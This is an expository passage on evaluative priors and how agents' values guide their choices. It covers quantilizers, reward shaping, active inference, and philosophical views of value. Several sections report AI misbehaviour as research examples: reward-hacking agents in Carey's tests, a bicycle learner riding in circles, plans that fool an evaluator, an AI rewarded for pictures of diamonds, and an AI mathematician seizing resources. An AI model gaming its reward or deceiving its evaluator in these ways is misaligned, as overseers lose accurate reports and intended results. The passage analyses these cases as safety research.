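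Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, varied β by giving people different amounts of time. Their 30 participants solved visual puzzles by making each of three circles black or white, so each puzzle had eight possible answers, one of them right. They practised on four puzzles, some shown more often than others, with 10 seconds per attempt. In the test they had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds and did not know which, so they could not adapt their strategy to the time available. This makes it more plausible that their priors and utilities stayed fixed.

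The less time people had, the more they relied on a prior that favoured the most common solution and the all-black or all-white answers. The predictions of Ortega and Stocker's model differed from the observed choices by 0.035 bits on average, compared with 0.050 bits for a model without a prior. The model without a prior did worse because it had to use the same utilities for all three time limits. At any single limit, it could have fitted just as well by including the prior's effect in the utilities. However, Ortega and Stocker estimated the prior from how often people gave each answer over the whole test, rather than measuring it separately, so it partly reflects the utilities too.

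### Quantilizers

The exponential rule can give almost all its probability to an action that the prior makes extremely unlikely. At β = 1, an agent will almost certainly choose an action with a prior of one in a million if its utility is 30 higher than that of every other action. This is dangerous when the utility function leaves something out. *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a program designed only to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash.

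Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, proposed the *quantilizer* as a safer design. It ranks actions by utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a *base distribution*, which might reflect how likely a person would be to take each action. Suppose the host's prior is the base distribution and q is 0.1. The top tenth then consists of risotto's 5% and another 5% from curry, so the quantilizer serves each half the time and never serves lasagne.

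The design limits harm even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let D(a) be the base probability of an action and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to one. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

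∑ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) ∑ D(a) c(a)

The expected cost is thus at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

Suppose one in a million of a trader's ordinary actions causes £10 million of damage and the rest cause none, so the trader's expected cost is £10 per action. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that imitates the trader has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing the damage, and an expected cost of at most £1,000 per action. It reaches those limits only if the harmful action is in the top 1% by utility. If the harmful action had the highest utility, a utility maximiser would take it every time.

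No rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. A rule that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution would break the guarantee if only that action were harmful. The guarantee therefore caps each action's probability at D(a)/q, where D(a) is its probability in the base distribution. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility under this cap by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows.

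An agent that draws n actions from the base distribution and takes the best is under a similar limit. It can only choose an action it has drawn, so no action becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. An agent with little time to think, like the one Ortega and Braun describe, gets some of the same protection even if no one designed it to.

### Objections to quantilizers

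The guarantee only limits harm relative to the base distribution, so the base distribution must be safe. If ordinary traders caused an average of £1 million of damage per action, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause an average of £100 million. One option is to base the distribution on human behaviour, whose usual harm people already tolerate, and to raise q when even a small multiple of that harm would be too much. Raising q sacrifices some performance, and at q = 1 the quantilizer only imitates people.

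Another worry is that a quantilizer might hand its task to a program that maximises utility, since this could produce excellent results. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is unusual in the base distribution. The bound applies to delegation as it does to any other action, so the reply is sound if people would very rarely delegate in this way.

A quantilizer can also do badly when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyses this problem by comparing an action's measured utility with its true value to the designer. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the measure can underestimate an action only by a limited amount. Without that limit, the base distribution may be acceptable only because some actions with low measured utility do enough good to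 offset the harm done by others. A quantilizer discards actions with low measured utility, so it may lose the beneficial ones and keep the harmful ones. In that case, imitating the base distribution is the only approach with a guarantee.

Repeated choices weaken the bound. Suppose a cook makes ten seasoning decisions, with a 1% chance of adding chilli at each. If adding chilli always ranks highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 adds it all ten times. If each dose makes the dish worse by the same amount, the quantilizer's expected harm is 100 times the cook's, as the bound allows. But if the dish is ruined only when it contains all ten doses, the cook's chance of ruining it is 10⁻²⁰ and the quantilizer's is 100%.

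The quantilizer could instead rank whole recipes and choose once, which would keep the chance of ruining the dish at or below 10⁻¹⁸. But it might have to draw very many complete plans to find good ones, and it could not adapt a plan to events without choosing again. Designers can keep the step-by-step version if they are confident that the total harm is just the sum of the harm from each step, which is hard to know in advance.

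Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the programs received a misleading score. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but scored points for being far to the right. A program trained to maximise the score parked on a hill and never finished. In another, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored points indefinitely.

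The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring recordings of people playing, and they did better than the maximisers in all three tasks. Compared with a program that imitated all the recordings, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the car and pinball tasks. The pinball result is disappointing because that was the only task in which the conditions for the guarantee held. The guarantee assumes that the program can sample exactly from the top fraction, whereas Carey's programs had to learn it from limited data, such as the roughly four games that make up the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings.

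### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

A designer can also guide an agent by adding rewards for progress, which is called *reward shaping*. These rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described training a program to ride a bicycle by rewarding it for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles because it earned the bonus again on every lap.

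Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a *potential* Φ(s), such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay.

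Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in kilometres. The cyclist gains 1 point for each kilometre towards the goal and loses 1 for each kilometre away from it, so a full circle earns nothing. In general, each intermediate state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. After T steps, the extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

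If the potential is zero wherever the task can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This is the same for every policy, so it cannot change which one is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change to the reward preserves the best policy in every environment.

Moving the prior into the reward, as Levine does, generally changes which action is best because the added term depends on the action. Given unlimited time, the host would serve risotto with utility U but curry with utility U′.

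The proof by Ng and colleagues concerns the best policy, which an agent with limited time may not find. Suppose a planner can look only three steps ahead and must choose between two routes that earn nothing in those steps but eventually earn 5 and 8. If the potential after three steps is 4 on the worse route and 1 on the better one, the planner will choose the worse route, though it would choose the better one if it could look all the way to the end, where the potential is zero.

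Learning by trial and error has the same problem. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The potential therefore acts like a prior, which experience gradually corrects. A good potential directs the learner towards useful actions early on. With a bad one, the learner may eventually find the best policy if it keeps trying every action, but if training ends early, it may still prefer actions that the potential made look good.

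### Goals written as probabilities

In *active inference*, a theory of how brains and other adaptive systems work, the goal takes the form of a prior. An agent constantly predicts what it will observe and acts to bring about the states it "expects" to be in. Its goal is a *preference distribution* P*(s), which assigns high probabilities to the states it is meant to reach. Unlike an evaluative prior, this distribution describes what the agent is trying to achieve.

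The agent scores a plan partly by its *risk*, which is how far the states it predicts are from the states it prefers:

∑ P(s | plan) log [P(s | plan)/P*(s)]

This is the same divergence that Ortega and Braun use, but applied to states instead of actions. The agent adds up the risk over all future steps, then makes further adjustments to favour plans it would learn from. The result is the plan's *expected free energy*, G. The agent gives each plan a prior probability proportional to e^(−G), so its goal produces a prior over plans. Calculating this prior takes considerable computation because the agent has to predict the results of every plan it scores.

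Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared four ways of writing the goal. The agents had to get from the top left to the bottom right of a grid of nine squares in four moves, without knowing at first what their moves did. Of the 256 possible plans, six worked. A *hard* preference put nearly all the probability on one square, while a *soft* one spread it over several squares according to their distance from the target. Both kinds were tested with and without *goal shaping*, which replaced a single preference for all steps with a separate one for each step, marking out a route. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 attempts.

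| Preference | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with goal shaping | All ten agents succeeded from attempt 8 onwards |
| Soft, with goal shaping | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout |
| Soft, without goal shaping | Success fell sharply around attempt 50, then recovered to at least 60% of agents in most attempts |
| Hard, without goal shaping | Similar to soft, but slightly fewer successes overall |

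Agents without goal shaping sometimes assigned a lower risk to plans that failed than to plans that worked. Suppose a hard preference gives the target a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. At each step, the risk is about 0.08 if the agent is sure it will be on the target, 4.6 if it is sure it will be somewhere else, and 1.9 if it has no idea where it will be. A familiar plan that works passes through three other squares before it reaches the target, so its total risk is about 13.9. If the agent has hardly tried a plan, it has no idea where it will be at each of the four steps, so the total risk is about 7.6. Goal shaping removes the problem for the marked route by making each square on it the preferred one at the right moment, which lowers the total to about 0.3.

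The agents without goal shaping still often succeeded because they weighed all the plans at each step instead of following only the most probable one. For each move, they added up the probabilities of the plans that recommended it, then took the move with the highest total. All six working plans consist of moves down and to the right, so their probabilities counted toward the same two moves.

Torresan and colleagues compare writing a preference distribution to designing a reward function, and goal shaping to reward shaping. But their goal shaping lacks the guarantee that potential-based shaping has. With hard preferences, it favours one of the six working routes and penalises the other five, although all six take four moves. The shaped agents also learned less about the effects of their moves. The agents without goal shaping eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest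 that these agents might cope better if a route became blocked, though the experiment did not test this.

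## Whether the prior is part of what the agent values

On the usual view, an agent's goal and its prior are separate. The goal determines which results are good, and the prior only helps the agent find them faster. A host who always thinks of lasagne first doesn't necessarily care about lasagne, since the habit just saves time. Ortega and Braun's rule fits this view because the prior matters less the more time their agent has to think. The view also implies that when a prior leads an agent away from what it wants, the agent should change the prior and keep the goal.

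*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) connects this separation with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who warned against inferring what ought to be from what is. Reinforcement learning usually keeps the two apart as well, since the designer first describes the possible states of the world and a reward function then scores them.

### Meat or dairy

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), imagines Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law, which forbids mixing meat and dairy. Masha later became an atheist. She says the rules no longer matter, and her feelings and choices are consistent with that. But when she plans lunch, she still asks "should I have meat or dairy?", and she still counts days from sunset.

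The question she asks can change what she eats. Asking "meat or dairy?" might lead her to compare a steak with a cheese omelette, while "spicy or mild?" might lead her to compare a curry with a soup. Aronowitz calls an agent's way of dividing up situations and actions its *state space*. The state space determines what counts as an option, and a prior policy gives each option a probability.

People don't always use the concepts they have. Someone who knows what jai alai is can plan a whole weekend without considering whether to play it. Two people can also divide the same situation differently, and so end up solving different problems. In a game of noughts and crosses, an experienced player might consider the board and the running score, because people take more risks when they are ahead. A beginner might instead watch for the opponent to wince.

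Aronowitz argues that Masha still partly values her former religious life, and that this value persists in how she divides her options. To defend this, Aronowitz has to show that such divisions are more than a by-product of a person's other values.

### Deriving a division from values

An agent could in principle work out the best division from its explicit values. Aronowitz uses a measure that Mark Ho and colleagues published in 2022, which gives the value of a representation c as

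VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where π_c is the best policy the agent can form using c, U is that policy's expected utility, and C is the cost of thinking in those terms.

Suppose a dinner scores 1 if everyone can eat it and 0 otherwise, and one guest cannot eat wheat. Half the meat dishes and half the dairy dishes contain wheat. A host who chooses meat or dairy and then picks a dish at random from that group scores 0.5 on average, while a host who picks from the dishes without wheat scores 1. If we subtract 0.1 for the effort of checking for wheat and nothing for telling meat from dairy, the scores are 0.5 for dividing the dishes by meat and dairy and 0.9 for dividing them by wheat, so the host should divide them by wheat.

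Aronowitz imagines a designer building three robots for the same set of hedge mazes. The robot that trims the hedges has to represent their height and length. The one that finds its way out needs only a floor plan, and the one that clears the paths needs the position and weight of each obstacle. Someone who saw only these representations could probably guess which robot had which job. But Aronowitz accepts the standard view for robots like these. The designer chose the representations to suit the robots' rewards, so we need only the rewards to know what each robot values.

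Amir and colleagues also tie divisions to goals, but they reject the idea that a neutral description of the world comes first. If someone only wants to walk to the park, every route there is equivalent. If they also want coffee, the routes split into those that pass the café and those that don't. In their theory, a goal ranks probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions ranked equally belong to the same *telic state*.

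Masha is a hard case for this theory. It implies that meat lunches and dairy lunches should have merged into one category for her once she stopped caring about the dietary rules, unless she still has some goal for which the difference matters.

### Where human divisions come from

Aronowitz argues that people do not derive their divisions from their current values. Her main evidence is research showing that people who break activity into events largely agree about where one event ends and the next begins, for instance when someone goes outdoors or drops a glass. Some differences follow language. In a 2018 study by Gerwien and von Stutterheim, participants watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction. French tends to use a new verb for each change, while German often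 covers the whole movement with one.

A limited agent also has good reason to keep old divisions. If it worked them out again each time its values changed, it would have to translate everything it had learned into the new terms, and that effort would be wasted if its values changed back.

Aronowitz concludes from this that a person's divisions contain information about values that is missing from their current explicit values, and that this information has intelligible causes. She thinks the best explanation is that the divisions are part of valuing. Masha is therefore ambivalent, because she is indifferent to mixing meat and dairy in one sense but still cares about it in another.

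The two views differ on how an agent can correct a repeated mistake. Aronowitz describes Hamza, who cares about birds and knows that a visible coating on windows protects them. But when he buys windows, he thinks only about whether to get single or double panes. He chooses double panes because they are slightly safer for birds on average, and misses the coated windows that would have been much safer. On the standard view, Hamza should change how he divides up windows. On Aronowitz's view, if he keeps making such mistakes, he is ambivalent about birds and could also become consistent by caring less about them.

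Zaid's case is the reverse. He has no interest in birds, but he makes so many plans with his bird-loving brother that he begins to categorize the world as his brother does. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid a reason to start caring about birds. She is not sure this conclusion is intuitive, but it would help explain how people can improve values that were already consistent.

### A defence of the standard view

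Evidence that divisions have their own causes does not show that they are values. French speakers' event boundaries have an intelligible cause that is independent of their current goals, but that is no reason to think French speakers care more about changes of direction. A value did produce Masha's question, but the question could be a habit that has outlasted the value. The evidence about people like Masha is also indirect, because Aronowitz found no study of whether abandoned values persist in people's divisions and infers that they do from how slowly memories change.

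A defender of the standard view could propose a test in which someone tells Masha that her question is a leftover and suggests another that is just as easy to use. If she switches without regret, the question was only a habit. If she is reluctant, or feels uneasy about a cheeseburger, she still cares about the rules, but we can now tell this from her feelings without considering how she divides her options. Hamza, reminded about coatings, would presumably be annoyed with himself and order coated windows, as we would expect if he cares about birds.

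Aronowitz concedes that her argument does not apply to ideal agents, which also helps the defender. An agent with unlimited computing power could compare every possible lunch directly, so the way it groups them need not affect its choice. If the grouping matters only because an agent is short of time, it looks like a shortcut. Aronowitz could reply that no human is an ideal agent, so a theory of human values has to describe people who depend on shortcuts.

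The defence seems right about Masha and Hamza, but it is less convincing when someone keeps failing to notice what matters. Suppose a man says he loves his sister but never asks how his plans will affect her. He apologises each time she points this out, but he never changes. At some point it becomes natural to say that he doesn't care enough, whatever he sincerely feels when reminded. Caring about people involves noticing what affects them, and Aronowitz cites this as one reason for her view.

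The test also gives a different result for unthinkable actions, which people refuse to weigh up however much time they have. The standard view can treat this refusal as a goal about how to think, but then the person values the exclusion itself rather than using it as a shortcut to something else. People's behavior won't always show whether an exclusion is a habit or a preference, because choices made under a single time limit can fit either.

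### Values that steer the search

In essays from 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner gave the prior a larger role in what it means to value something. Turner describes a value as an influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. Someone who values candy has thousands of small tendencies, such as planning to get candy when they are hungry and it seems obtainable. The person would still value candy after losing one of these tendencies, so the value does not have to be precise.

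Turner was arguing against designs in which an AI searches for the plan that an evaluator scores highest. Every evaluator makes mistakes, and a wide search tends to find the plans that the evaluator overrates most. Suppose one plan in a million would wrongly get the top score. An agent that examines five random plans has about a 5 in a million chance of finding one, while an agent that examines ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it.

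Turner illustrated the alternative with two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One child cares about whether his mother judges that he is working hard, so his best plan may be to deceive her. The other cares about working hard. That value influences which plans he thinks of, and he has no reason to look for one that would fool his own judgement. If he saw that a line of thought was likely to mislead him, he would avoid it, because he would get less work done if he were misled. Turner concluded that an agent's values need not withstand a search for their flaws, because those values guide what the agent searches for.

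Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion that having only two or three candidates does not in itself provide safety. The candidates are presumably not random, so their safety depends on what produced them. If training leads an agent to propose plans that fool its evaluator one time in ten, five candidates will include at least one such plan 41% of the time. Quantilizers have the same limitation, since they are only as safe as the distribution they draw from.

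Shah also pointed out that an agent can do harm without fooling itself. Suppose designers want an AI to make diamonds but mistakenly reward it for putting a picture of diamonds in front of its camera. The AI may come to value pictures of diamonds, and it will then use all its intelligence to produce them.

The two also disagreed about a planner that Turner had sketched. It starts with an empty plan. It then draws five possible changes, accepts one if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds, and repeats these steps until it finds no further improvement. Shah thought this was just a search for plans that score well with the part of the agent that evaluates diamonds.

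Turner replied that designers cannot swap the part of an agent that proposes plans independently of the part that judges them. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman judge plans differently and also think of different plans, because each has spent years learning about the things they value. An AI rewarded for making diamonds would learn to think of ways to make diamonds, while one rewarded for high ratings would learn to think about the rater. Shah agreed that their histories would make them different, but said that anyone making an argument about safety then had to explain how to give an AI the right history. Turner acknowledged that he had not found a satisfactory definition of the kind of agent he was warning against.

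Another participant questioned whether values would still work as Turner described in a more reflective agent. Suppose the hard-working child moves to a tropical island, where he has recorded lessons and a grandmother who keeps baking cakes. The situations that used to prompt him to study are gone, but he can still study if he makes hard work an explicit goal and plans around the distractions. A reflective agent might do this with all its values, and a mistake in how it stated one of them could then matter a great deal. Someone else replied that the child's existing tendencies must have led him to adopt the goal, but even if they did, he could still adopt a badly stated one.

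The same discussion distinguishes choosing a plan because it seems good from trying to make plans seem good. Anyone who plans does the first, while someone who does the second resembles a hedonist who cares only about feeling satisfied. Turner's argument is a good reason not to build an AI that tries to make plans seem good, but it does not show that an AI that chooses plans because they seem good will have the values its designers intended.

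### Keeping and dropping thoughts

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, proposes a mechanism by which values could steer thinking. He thinks the brain responds to a thought, such as the idea of opening the window, with a signal he calls *valence*. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and may lead to action; otherwise, if it is negative, the brain drops the thought and picks another, partly at random. He compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while things are going well and otherwise tumbles in a random new direction.

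Some valence is innate, as with pain, and some is learned. Valence also depends on expected results, so the idea of walking to get candy can appeal to someone who does not enjoy the walk. In the long run, the brain stops producing thoughts that keep getting negative valence. The brain therefore uses the same signal to judge current options and to influence which ones come to mind later. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, attribute these two roles to different kinds of value.

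Byrnes holds that valence belongs to thoughts, not to actions. "I'll go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" may have positive valence, while "I'll go to the loud, cold, smelly gym" has negative valence, though both describe the same trip. Whether the person goes can depend on which thought comes up. This supports Aronowitz's claim that the way people describe their options affects what they do, but it doesn't make the description something the person values, since they may wish the smell had never come to mind.

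Everyday behaviour is a weak test of the theory. Byrnes says it should seem almost a tautology that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If someone does a dreaded chore, some part of the thought, such as getting it over with, must have been motivating. No action could then count as a counterexample, so supporting the theory requires evidence of a signal in the brain that works as he describes.

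### Acting within a practice

In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), Peli Grietzer argues that rational people act according to the standards of *practices* such as mathematics, friendship and art, and don't have goals in the usual sense. A practice consists of actions, habits, resources and ways of judging what people do, all of which help to sustain it. Grietzer's slogan is "promote x x-ingly". For example, a mathematician wants mathematics to flourish and tries to bring this about by doing good mathematics, not by bribing journals.

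Grietzer gives a rough formula for qualities such as kindness, which people can practise in anything they do. The value of an action a is

f(kindness of a) + g(expected kindness of the agent's later actions, given a)

where both functions have a maximum and that of g is lower. Suppose f can contribute at most 10 points and g at most 3. Visiting a sick friend might score 8 + 1 = 9, and training volunteers to make such visits might score 7 + 3 = 10. A cruel act scores at most 0 + 3 = 3, however much kindness it would lead to later. The agent will accept a slightly less kind action for the sake of the future, but not a cruel one.

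This works well only if doing something excellently is also a good way to promote more of it. Grietzer finds this pattern in Terence Tao's description of good mathematics as tending to lead to more good mathematics. There are exceptions. If a billionaire promised 100 billion dollars to mathematical research on condition that a famous mathematician did some long division by hand, the long division would be the most useful calculation to do, but it would not be excellent mathematics.

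Grietzer's account explains why some options never occur to a mathematician, but the boundaries of a practice are hard to draw. Picking up a pen seems to be part of doing mathematics, but it is less clear whether taking the bus to the office or buying amphetamines to stay awake is. Grietzer asks the same question about an AI mathematician that opens a programming tool or takes over the Earth's resources for computing. Grietzer proposes adding practices that support other practices, and virtues such as honesty that apply to all of them, but admits that the boundaries remain difficult. Grietzer also argues that agents of this kind would keep their values more reliably during training, but experiments have not yet established this.

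A defender of the standard view can restate the mathematician's aim as the goal that mathematics advance by mathematical means. Grietzer concedes that a utility function, though an unnatural-looking one, can describe such an agent. On this restatement, refusing to bribe a journal is part of the goal, and more time to think would not make bribery acceptable. A hunch about which lemma to try first is still a prior, because the mathematician would drop it after finding a better route.

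Tao also describes a sense that a piece of mathematics is "on to something", which is harder to classify. It helps mathematicians decide what to work on, as an evaluative prior does, but it is also part of how they judge whether finished work is good. If Tao is right, they could not fully replace this sense with a separate list of goals, because their idea of good mathematics develops along with their sense of what is promising.

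### Goals as models

In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo suggests that an agent's goal is a model of how it wants the world to be, similar to its model of how the world is. The world-model mainly predicts what the agent will observe, while the goal-model mainly "predicts" what the agent will do. If so, the goal itself would produce candidate actions, without a separate prior.

Ngo contrasts this with a utility function, which scores every possible world, usually based on fairly simple features. An architect with a vision of a great cathedral may be unable to score all possible cathedrals, or to weigh a chance of building one against a different chance of building another, but can still see which change would bring the design closer to the ideal. Similarly, a rocket locked on to a target corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

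This works best near the goal. A school student who wants to run a large company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, and must first choose among possible careers. Ngo suggests that people make such choices by keeping a self-image, such as "I'm a good person", and favouring plans that fit it. This could explain why some people never consider stealing. It is less clear what it implies about Masha, who sees herself as secular but still asks the old question.

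Ngo calls the idea inchoate and says he does not know exactly what a world-model is. A commenter on the post discusses decision transformers, a simple existing version of the idea. These programs learn to predict what happens in recorded games, then act by predicting what a player who went on to win would do. They play reasonably well and need little computation, but they can treat coincidences as causes, and they do not reliably choose the action most likely to succeed.

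The second fault arises because such a program does not separate what people usually do from what works. Suppose a host served lasagne at 90 dinners, 45 of which went well, and risotto at 10, 9 of which went well. Lasagne was served at 83% of the successful dinners, so a program that imitates those dinners will usually make lasagne, although risotto is much more likely to succeed. Ngo's goal-model might avoid this mistake because it is supposed to represent an ideal rather than a record of past successes. But he does not yet have a way to build one, or to tell which of its suggestions come from what the agent wants and which come from habit.

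## Evaluations specified by designers or learned from experience

A designer can specify an agent's evaluative prior in advance, or the agent can learn it from experience. Most working systems do some of each.

### How an agent could store its values

Economists often describe a person's values as a ranking of situations from best to worst. Pollock argues that no agent could store such a ranking. Suppose 150 features of a situation matter to the agent, such as whether it is in pain or has company. Each can be present or absent, which makes 300 simple facts. Combinations of these facts matter too, so Pollock estimates that the ranking would need at least 2³⁰⁰ entries. His count includes contradictory combinations, such as having company and being alone. Without them, the ranking would still need 3¹⁵⁰ entries, or about 4 × 10⁷¹. Pollock cites an estimate that human memory holds about 10⁹ bits.

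An agent that stores numbers needs only about 300 entries, one for each fact, because it can add the numbers. If hot food is worth 4 and good company is worth 3, then hot food in good company is worth 7 and needs no entry of its own. Ranks can't be added this way. Suppose someone ranks a holiday above a concert and a concert above a film. If the three are worth 5, 3 and 1, the holiday is worth more than the concert and the film together. If they are worth 5, 4 and 3, the ranking is the same, but the holiday is worth less than the other two together.

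Adding the values of separate features gives the wrong total when the features interact, as when someone eats a dill pickle before ice cream. For such cases, Pollock's agent stores an extra entry for the combination, which overrides the entries for its parts. Suppose ice cream is worth 4, a pickle 1, good company 3, and ice cream after a pickle −2. Eating the pickle and then the ice cream in good company is worth −2 + 3 = 1, not 8. Without an entry for a combination, the agent assumes that the features do not interact. Pollock defends this assumption as part of how people reason about causes. We expect a cause that works in one situation to keep working when other things are added, until we learn otherwise.

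The saving depends on interactions being fairly rare. Listing every pair of 150 features would add 11,175 entries, and listing every group of three would add another 551,300. A computer could easily store them, but someone would have to find out what each combination was worth.

### Where the values come from

Pollock's objection to writing all 300 entries by hand is that an agent can value only what it has a concept of. To value democracy, it needs the concept of democracy, which seems to require a great deal of knowledge about the world, and "mother" and "father" may not be much simpler. Building in that knowledge is a huge task, as Pollock illustrates with Cyc, a project to write down a model of the world by hand. The agent would also fail wherever the world differed from its built-in model. Pollock concludes that an agent in an unrestricted environment has to acquire its complex values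 as it learns about the world.

He doubts that an agent can derive values from facts alone, so he thinks it must start with some simple likings. In people, these include responses to hunger, thirst, tiredness and pain, which require no concepts. Some simple concepts can be innate too. A field mouse can be born with a fear of certain shapes, such as a hawk's shadow, but probably not with a fear of hawks. A designer can also build in concepts about the agent itself, because its structure stays the same wherever it goes.

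These responses combine into a general feeling of how much the agent likes its present situation. The agent learns which features tend to raise or lower that feeling, and stores the average effect, added up over time, as the feature's value. Through conditioning, beliefs also come to affect the feeling. A child who likes being fed may come to like the sound of plates, and a much longer chain of associations might lead someone to like democracy. Pollock calls conditioning a crude mechanism, but sees no other way to attach values to concepts the agent was not born with.

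Evaluations learned this way can be wrong. Pollock describes a woman who travels abroad for years and says she likes it, although she never enjoys her trips. When she notices this, she should value travel less. The feeling itself can also mislead. A machine that convinced a physicist he had found a unified theory would make him content, but he wanted to find the theory, not just to believe he had. Pollock's agent therefore judges its situation by how much it would like it if it knew the relevant facts.

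Language models support the first part of Pollock's argument and cast doubt on the second. As Pollock would have expected, they learned the concept of democracy from huge amounts of human text instead of having it written in by hand. But they learned it by predicting words, without first having likings about food or pain. A developer can then refer to democracy in an instruction, or reward answers that people judge to respect it. Pollock considered building in a value from the start or growing it from simple likings, but not letting the agent learn the concept first and attaching a value to it afterwards.

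Human text also contains people's evaluations, so a language model can suggest soup for a cold evening without ever having been hungry. However, a model can predict what people value without valuing it, since it can describe a tyrant's aims as well as a democrat's. A developer who rewards a model for respecting democracy may also only teach it to sound respectful. Pollock's traveller can discover her mistake by noticing that she isn't enjoying herself, but it is unclear what would reveal such a mistake to a language model.

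### An expert's rules against learned ones

Abel, Hershkowitz and colleagues (2015), in *Goal-Based Action Priors*, compared a prior written by an expert with one learned by a program. Their agent played Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up and place blocks. It had five kinds of task: digging for gold, smelting gold, getting past a wall, crossing a trench, and crossing open ground. Some worlds contained lava, which the agent had to avoid.

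Both priors used yes-or-no features to prune actions. Each feature paired a fact about the situation with a goal, such as "there is lava in front, and the goal is to reach a certain place". The expert's prior used an OR rule: the expert listed the features that might make each action worthwhile, and the planner considered an action only if at least one of its features was present. For example, the agent could turn if there was lava in front of it, and could destroy a block if it needed gold ore and was looking at gold.

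The learned prior was a *naive Bayes* model, which estimates the probability that an action a is among the best available:

P(a is best | φ₁, …, φₙ) ∝ P(a is best) × P(φ₁ | a is best) × … × P(φₙ | a is best)

where φ₁ to φₙ are the features. The model is "naive" because it assumes that the features are independent of one another once we know whether the action is best. To estimate the probabilities, the researchers generated 100 small worlds, computed the best policy for each, and counted how often each action was best and which features were present at the time.

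Suppose destroying a block is best in 10% of situations, and the agent is looking at gold in 90% of those situations but only 5% of the others. The probability that destroying the block is best is then 67% when the agent is looking at gold and about 1% when it isn't. The planner pruned any action whose probability was below 0.2 divided by the number of actions. With ten actions the threshold would be 2%, so the agent would consider destroying a block only when it was looking at gold.

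The training worlds had 1,000 to 10,000 states, while the 100 test worlds had 50,000 to 1,000,000. In the table, a plan's cost is 1 for each ordinary step and 10 for each step into lava. An update is one revision of the planner's estimate of a state's value.

| Prior | Planning time | Updates | Cost of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 242.0 seconds | 34,694 | 36.4 |
| Expert's | 166.4 seconds | 24,804 | 22.7 |
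| Learned | 93.1 seconds | 14,288 | 10.6 |

The learned prior did best on every measure, but nearly all the time it saved came from one task. On that task, crossing open ground, the planner took 877 seconds without a prior, 505 with the expert's and 246 with the learned one. On the other four tasks, it averaged about 46, 59 and 45 seconds, so the expert's prior slowed it down. These times are unreliable because the researchers used computers of different speeds, and they include the time the planner spent checking features. The number of updates is a fairer measure of search, and on those four tasks the learned prior cut it by about half and the expert's by about a quarter.

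The learned prior also made some plans worse. When the agent had to dig for gold, the average plan cost was 12.7 with the learned prior and 6.5 with either the expert's prior or no prior. Abel and colleagues explain that the learned prior sometimes ruled out destroying a block when that was the best action.

The comparison did not cleanly separate human from machine knowledge. Some of the learned model's advantage may come from its form, because it could weigh one feature against another while the expert's rule had to be all or nothing. The researchers also chose the model's 51 features, the training tasks and the pruning threshold.

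Abel (2015), in *Learning to Plan in Complex Stochastic Domains*, also tried logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight w and estimates the probability as

1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁φ₁ + … + wₙφₙ)))

Logistic regression adjusts its weights together during training, so it can split the weight between two features that carry the same information, whereas naive Bayes would count that information twice. With only six features, on obstacle courses of more than a million states, this prior cut planning time from 474 to 78 seconds. The plans' average cost fell from 81.8 to either 10.7 or 17.1 (Abel gives both figures). He used a different planner and only one kind of task, so the results do not show whether logistic regression is better than naive Bayes.

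An expert's rules can be useful without any training worlds. Abel and colleagues wrote rules for a robot that helps a person make brownies, including one that a whisk is only for wet ingredients. Without a prior, the planner ran out of its allotted attempts on nearly every trial, and its plans had a cost of about 123. With the rules, it planned how to mix the dry ingredients in 10 seconds instead of 56, with a plan cost of 6.5.

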